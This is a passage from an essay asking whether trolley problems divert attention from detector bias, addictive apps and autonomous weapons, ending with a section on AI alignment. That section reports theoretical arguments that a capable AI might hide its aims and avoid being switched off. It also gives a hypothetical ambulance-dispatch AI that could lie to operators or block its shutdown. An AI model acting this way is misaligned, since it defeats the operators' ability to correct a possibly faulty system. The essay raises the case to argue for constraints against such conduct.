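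In *Not OK, Computer*, Ciuffo (2017) argued that the trolley problem "distracts from more realistic concerns about AI such as managing bias" and making systems transparent. He also complained that it erodes public trust and could lead frightened policymakers to hold back useful technology. These two complaints are in tension, since publicity about biased software erodes trust too.

The Next Web's *A beginner's guide to AI* (2021) contrasts trolley questions with racist hiring tools, facial recognition and software that predicts crime. It goes further than Ciuffo by saying such questions are "usually meant to distract from the real situation", but gives no evidence of anyone's motives.

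The legal scholar Julia Powles included trolley questions in a list of "seductive diversions" in a 2018 talk. She thought they drew attention away from the power of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Her list also included much of the debate about bias, the problem Ciuffo wanted people to concentrate on. When engineers improve a facial recognition system that works badly on Black women, it becomes better at surveilling them, and nobody has asked whether to use it at all.

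In *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, Karl Iagnemma worried about road deaths and thought trolley cases could distract regulators from getting safe self-driving cars onto the road. He headed a self-driving car company and had a commercial interest in faster approval, but about 40,200 Americans had died in crashes in 2016.

Nobody prominent seems to have made the whole argument about weapons or addiction. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz came close in *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (Nautilus, 2018). He called the potential harm of AI designed to kill "much more pressing" than the dilemmas of self-driving cars, which states the second premise but not the third. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017), Rahtz called autonomous weapons perhaps the most urgent problem in AI, but he compared them with unemployment and the long-term risks of AI.

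For addiction, it is hard to find even a comparison with the trolley problem. Danaylov (2019), in *Ex-Google Design Ethicist Tristan Harris on Technology and Human Downgrading*, calls the trolley dilemma an "extreme, niche case" that computer scientists mistake for the whole of ethics. He mentions it only in passing, while criticising how Harris, who campaigns against manipulative technology, understands ethics. Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, complains about misplaced attention in a passage that Vendrov and Nixon quote, but it is objecting to talk of machines surpassing human abilities. The arguments that weapons and addiction are more urgent are still worth testing, because they could be sound even if nobody has made them.

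### Software that sees some people less well

A self-driving car's planning software can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern had people label the skin tone of pedestrians in American driving photographs, then ran standard detection models on them. The models were about five percentage points less precise for darker-skinned pedestrians, and neither poor light nor blocked views explained the gap.

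The evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults is stronger than the evidence for the better-known claim about race. In 2019, Martim Brandão found that 24 leading detectors missed children more often. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors in 2023 and reported a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between children and adults, and one of 7.5 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned people. A later version of their paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still gives the age gap as about 20 points but puts much less emphasis on skin colour.

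These were research models working from camera images. Many commercial cars also use lidar and radar, which should make skin colour matter less, although small children are still smaller targets than adults. A detector also processes many images of the same person, so missing them in one may only delay the car's reaction.

A delay can matter a great deal, however. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car hits them at about 21 km/h if it brakes at once. Suppose the detector takes half a second longer to recognise a child. The car covers almost 7 metres in that time, and its speed on impact is then

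$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 3.1} \approx 12 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 43 km/h. The half-second is invented, but the calculation shows how a flaw in detection could do more harm than the choice between two reasonable crash rules. Nobody outside the companies can say how often this happens. Waymo's crash totals count injured pedestrians without giving their skin colour.

Biased software has hurt people elsewhere. The Dutch tax authority used a system that scored childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

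The software was only part of the cause. It helped determine which families were affected by picking out applications for officials to check. The officials then applied very harsh rules, under which a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. No family is known to have suffered comparable harm because a self-driving car applied the wrong answer to a trolley case, so the second premise is true of bias.

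### Apps that people can't put down

Social media companies use AI to choose what each person sees next. Vendrov and Nixon point out that the most popular of these recommender systems optimise for what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent. In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Velasquez (2020) argues that companies commonly design their platforms in ways that make them addictive, and that managers and governments should treat this as a serious moral problem.

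Heavy use isn't necessarily addiction, because people also spend hours on things they are glad to have done. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to separate the two in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks and gave some a tool for limiting their future use. The people who were paid kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their use was habit. Many of those with the tool chose to restrict themselves, which suggests that they had been using social media more than they wanted to. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

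That is a lot of unwanted time, but the amount doesn't show how much harm it does. In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their wellbeing improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If a platform lowered the wellbeing of one user in fifty by a full standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which an experiment of ordinary size would probably miss. Experiments on adults also provide little evidence about children, who are at the centre of the legal disputes.

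Evidence about chatbots is newer and weaker. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported on 981 people who had used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

Lawson reports in *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* that in 2026 a California jury held Meta and Google liable for fuelling a young woman's childhood addiction to their platforms. A civil jury has to decide whether a company's conduct probably harmed one plaintiff, not estimate its effect on teenagers in general, so the verdict and the small average effects found in the experiments could both be right. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a California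 bill and a lawsuit that also treat social media as addictive for young people, but it doubts that addiction is the only good account of what companies do wrong.

Williams (2018) argues in *Freedom of Attention* that waiting for proof of causation is a mistake. He says the technology changes too quickly, and its users differ too much, for researchers ever to understand its effects the way they understand a drug's. He compares demanding randomised trials before reforming the industry to asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. In his view, nobody should have to put up with technology that works against them, whatever the measured damage.

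Williams gives a reason to act before the science is complete, but the experiments by Allcott and his colleagues show that he is too pessimistic about the science. His argument also can't show that addiction is more urgent than other problems, because a ranking needs at least a rough idea of how much harm each problem does, and he says we needn't wait for that. Compulsive use affects far more people than forced choices between crash victims do, so it probably satisfies the second premise on scale alone. But the estimate of harm per person is far less certain than it is for a family that the Dutch state wrongly accused of fraud.

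### Weapons that choose their targets

People have used simple autonomous weapons for a long time. Rahtz points out that a land mine kills without anyone approving the particular victim, and that automated sentry guns were already on the border between North and South Korea when he wrote. Newer weapons can also search for targets.

In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the Kargu, a small Turkish drone that carries explosives. Its manufacturer advertised that it could track people, recognise faces and hit targets autonomously, and Russell had read that Turkey planned to deploy it in Syria that year. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters in 2020, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel didn't make clear whether the drones had chosen their own targets in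 that attack or killed anyone. In Ukraine, both armies have used drones that fly the last stretch of an attack by themselves, usually after an operator has picked the target.

Russell's main objection to autonomous weapons concerns scale. A computer can repeat a task a billion times because nobody has to press a button each time. If no human has to approve each killing, he argues, the number of people a small group can kill depends mostly on how many weapons it can buy. If an operator needs two minutes to approve a strike, a thousand strikes in ten minutes would require 200 operators, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. One person could order the same thousand strikes with fully autonomous weapons.

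Military AI that helps human analysts doesn't remove this limit. Nautilus reports that the Pentagon's Project Maven, which identifies objects in drone video, was meant to let one analyst do two or three times as much work. An army using it for targeting would still need people in proportion to the number of attacks.

Russell adds that such weapons would leave no radioactive crater and could pick out particular kinds of people, which would make them attractive for ethnic cleansing. In a Create Digital article, Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, calls them "weapons of mass destruction" for similar reasons. Rahtz emphasises that once an arms race had led several countries to produce the weapons cheaply, some would reach the black market.

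The mass killing that Russell describes is still a prediction. Rahtz also mentions, in favor of autonomous weapons, that they might obey the laws of war more reliably than frightened soldiers do and that they keep soldiers out of danger. But a prediction can justify urgency if a rule is much easier to agree on before the weapons spread. A single massacre of that kind could also kill more people than years of unavoidable self-driving car crashes are likely to.

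Progress towards such a rule was slow at first. Rahtz reports that governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for three years before agreeing, at the end of 2016, to set up a group of experts. When he wrote, it was unclear whether the talks would lead to a complete ban or only limits on how armies use the weapons.

### Whether trolley cases took the attention

The second premise is well supported for bias, compulsive use and weapons, though for different reasons. The third is a causal claim, and plenty of evidence that trolley cases were popular doesn't establish it. Even Barack Obama discussed them in a 2016 interview with *Wired*. The blog post *Yikes* complained that the problem was "definitely not important enough to merit the attention of the President". Perhaps so, but Obama might otherwise have spent that time on something even less useful.

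Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why attention to one subject can either hurt or help its neighbour. If there is a fixed pool of attention, every hour one subject gains is an hour the other loses. But one subject may also bring new people into the field, some of whom move on to the other. Suppose each extra hour people spend on trolley cases takes $d$ hours away from bias and brings $s$ hours of new attention to it. The net effect on bias is

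$$s - d,$$

and the third premise requires this to be negative. Nobody seems to have measured either number for trolley cases.

Häggström was writing about a different dispute, between people who study AI's present harms and people who fear a catastrophe. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that other risks from AI were as important as extinction and "much more urgent". They also suspected that focusing on rogue AI could make some of those risks worse, because the companies warning of extinction were proposing regulations that would entrench their power. This mechanism is more specific than a general shortage of attention, and it has no obvious counterpart for trolley cases.

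Häggström describes two early studies of whether warnings about extinction distracted from present harms. Grunewald tracked various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023, and found that they rose substantially over the rest of the year. The warnings may not have caused the rise, because public interest in AI was growing for many other reasons. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to dealing with present harms. Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, calls the evidence inconclusive.

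It is also only an analogy, because a warning about extinction may make people worry about AI in general, whereas a cartoon about a grandmother and a child could make AI ethics seem silly. Researchers could easily adapt Friedrich's method by giving some people an article about a trolley case for cars and others an article about battery range, then asking everyone how much testing of detectors for bias the law should require.

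Russell blamed the lack of a weapons treaty on the need for consensus at the Geneva talks, where the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed one. None of them would probably have changed its position if philosophers had written less about the trolley problem. On addiction, companies that earn money from advertising have an obvious reason to keep people scrolling, and the dispute over causation helps them resist change.

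Near the end of a day-long conference on AI, Powles remarked in her talk that speakers had hardly mentioned the trolley problem, "thankfully", but hadn't mentioned the big technology companies at all. Her remark is accidental evidence that the companies can be neglected even when trolley cases get little attention.

Trolley cases also did not stop people from discussing other questions about cars. Roff wrote for Brookings in 2018 that introducing them was like a "death knell of any serious conversation" on the subject. But Geisslinger and Tolksdorf later built planners to distribute ordinary risk, and only three of the German ethics commission's twenty rules dealt directly with dilemmas.

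One subject is more likely to divert attention from another when the same people would work on both. A philosopher who writes about swerving could easily have written about approach speeds, and a transport regulator who asks companies for a crash rule has less time to ask about their braking distances. Few of these people would otherwise have been negotiating arms treaties or auditing Dutch benefits. Himmelreich's version of the complaint is therefore easier to believe than Ciuffo's. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Himmelreich called extreme situations "a distraction" from designing crosswalks and whole traffic systems.

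*The Social Impact of Trolley Problems* gives a deliberately absurd example of how this could happen. A child falls through a hole in the roof of a road tunnel and lands in front of a self-driving car, which can hit either the child or a barrier. A long argument about what the car should do might distract everyone from asking why there was a hole. This is a fair warning, but people could repair the roof and still discuss what the car should do.

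### What trolley cases can add

The usual reply to the urgency argument is that a society can work on several problems at once. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias but also says that people need to confront bias urgently.

This is a reply to critics who want people to stop discussing trolley cases altogether, but it doesn't help someone deciding where one research grant or one year of work would do the most good. For that person, what matters most is how neglected a problem is, and trolley cases are less neglected than, say, measuring how long cars take to detect children.

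Another reply is that trolley cases get people interested in the ethics of self-driving cars. The philosopher Pamela Robinson, who has worked on ethical algorithms for cars, told Pacific Standard in *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* that the cases are useful with people who doubt that ethics matters for these cars at all. A case in which the car must hit one person or another makes it obvious that somebody has to make a moral decision. Robinson also asks broader questions, such as whether cars should carry more of the burden of moral decisions because they react faster than human drivers, and whether they will be good or bad for society.

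But people can learn the wrong lesson from an introduction. Robinson notes that surveys about cars leave out Foot's contrast between the tram driver and the judge, which makes counting lives look like the natural method. They also present a single crash, whereas a car's rule applies repeatedly. If cars learned to aim for SUVs because SUV occupants are better protected, people might buy smaller cars to avoid being targeted. And a survey like the Moral Machine may leave people thinking that ethics consists of asking what different cultures prefer. A teacher can correct these misunderstandings in an hour, but readers who take a newspaper quiz usually get no correction.

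The strongest reply is that the problems said to be more urgent also involve trade-offs between lives. An engineer could make a car detect more children by having it react to weaker evidence that a child is there. The car would then also brake for more shadows and plastic bags, and some of the drivers behind would run into it. If the change prevented ten serious injuries to children each year and caused thirty minor neck injuries to drivers, most people would probably accept it, but they might not if it caused a thousand. Better sensors or training images could reduce both kinds of injury, so engineers should try those first, but someone will still have to decide how much evidence should make the car brake.

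Targeting raises similar questions. A Lawfare article on autonomous weapons points out that other autonomous systems will also raise dilemmas about when a machine may take actions likely to kill, including whether it may kill a few people to save many. It adds that the law won't make a driver pay damages for failing to steer into a wall to spare some children, but a programmer can decide in advance whether a car will do so. The programmer of a weapon may likewise have to decide how many civilian deaths would rule out an attack, which is the same problem as the tactical bomber's.

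These examples show that bias and weapons raise questions for moral philosophy. They give less support to using trolley cases, because the threshold for detecting children depends on probabilities and on comparing different injuries, which standard trolley cases leave out. The worst dangers also don't involve dilemmas. When a government sends drones to kill an ethnic minority, the problem isn't that it lacks a better theory of when one may sacrifice the few for the many, and the Dutch tax authority didn't face a difficult choice between two groups of victims.

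### Choosing a machine's values and making them hold

People who work on alignment have a different reason for thinking that trolley cases focus on the wrong problem. According to AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, many researchers consider alignment unsolved and difficult. If nobody can reliably give a system any particular aim, it hardly matters yet whether the system should pull the lever.

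Russell explains the difficulty with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it, which is fairly safe while the machine is weak. A chess program won't win by bribing the referee because it isn't capable of finding that strategy. A much more capable system might find many ways to achieve its objective that its designers never thought to forbid.

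Häggström's account of the danger depends on two claims. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a highly intelligent system could in principle have making paperclips as its only goal. The second is that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones. Whether a system's goal is to make paperclips or nearly anything else, it has a reason to acquire resources, avoid being switched off, and hide its aims until it is strong enough to pursue them openly.

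Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values. Killing people for paperclips seems wrong to us because of what we value, and the system may not share those values. So when a language model answers a trolley case well in a test, this shows at most that it can reproduce a moral judgement.

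Arbital's *AI alignment* lists some of the technical problems. One is how to build a system that can paint all cars pink without also turning everything else within its reach pink. Another is how to build a system whose only goal is to switch itself off, and which doesn't build helpers to make sure it stays off. Foot, Thomson and a strict utilitarian would all agree on what should happen in these cases, but their agreement doesn't show how to make the machine do it.

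Even if a machine does what it is told, somebody must choose its aims, and a machine that pursues a bad aim is dangerous too. A recommender system that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning may be doing exactly what its designers asked, if they asked it to increase the time users spend on it. Russell says that people generally want a weapon to do what they tell it and nothing more, so a perfectly obedient drone would suit a dictator. For this reason, he keeps his worry about autonomous weapons separate from his worry about losing control of AI. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would not solve the problem of autonomous weapons.

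An essay from the Prindle Institute calls the written principles that Anthropic gives its model Claude a reasonable attempt at the alignment problem, but warns that failing to analyse a system's moral rules precisely adds to the risk. Trolley cases are one way to analyse such rules, though they help little in deciding whether to measure what users want by time spent or by something better.

Trolley problems are more relevant to choosing between two kinds of rule. Suppose an AI system manages ambulances for a large city, and its operators decide to switch it off because they suspect a fault. The system calculates that five patients will die during the changeover. If its only rule is to minimise harm, it has a reason to lie to the operators or block the shutdown. If it also has a firm constraint against deceiving or resisting them, it lets them proceed.

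The Transplant case makes the constraint look less strange, since almost everybody accepts a similar one for the surgeon. The designers also have a simpler reason to want it. The operators may be right that the system is faulty, and a faulty system's estimate of five deaths could be wrong. Even a convinced utilitarian could therefore support the constraint. The engineers would still have to make sure that the system kept to it when its own calculations favoured breaking it.
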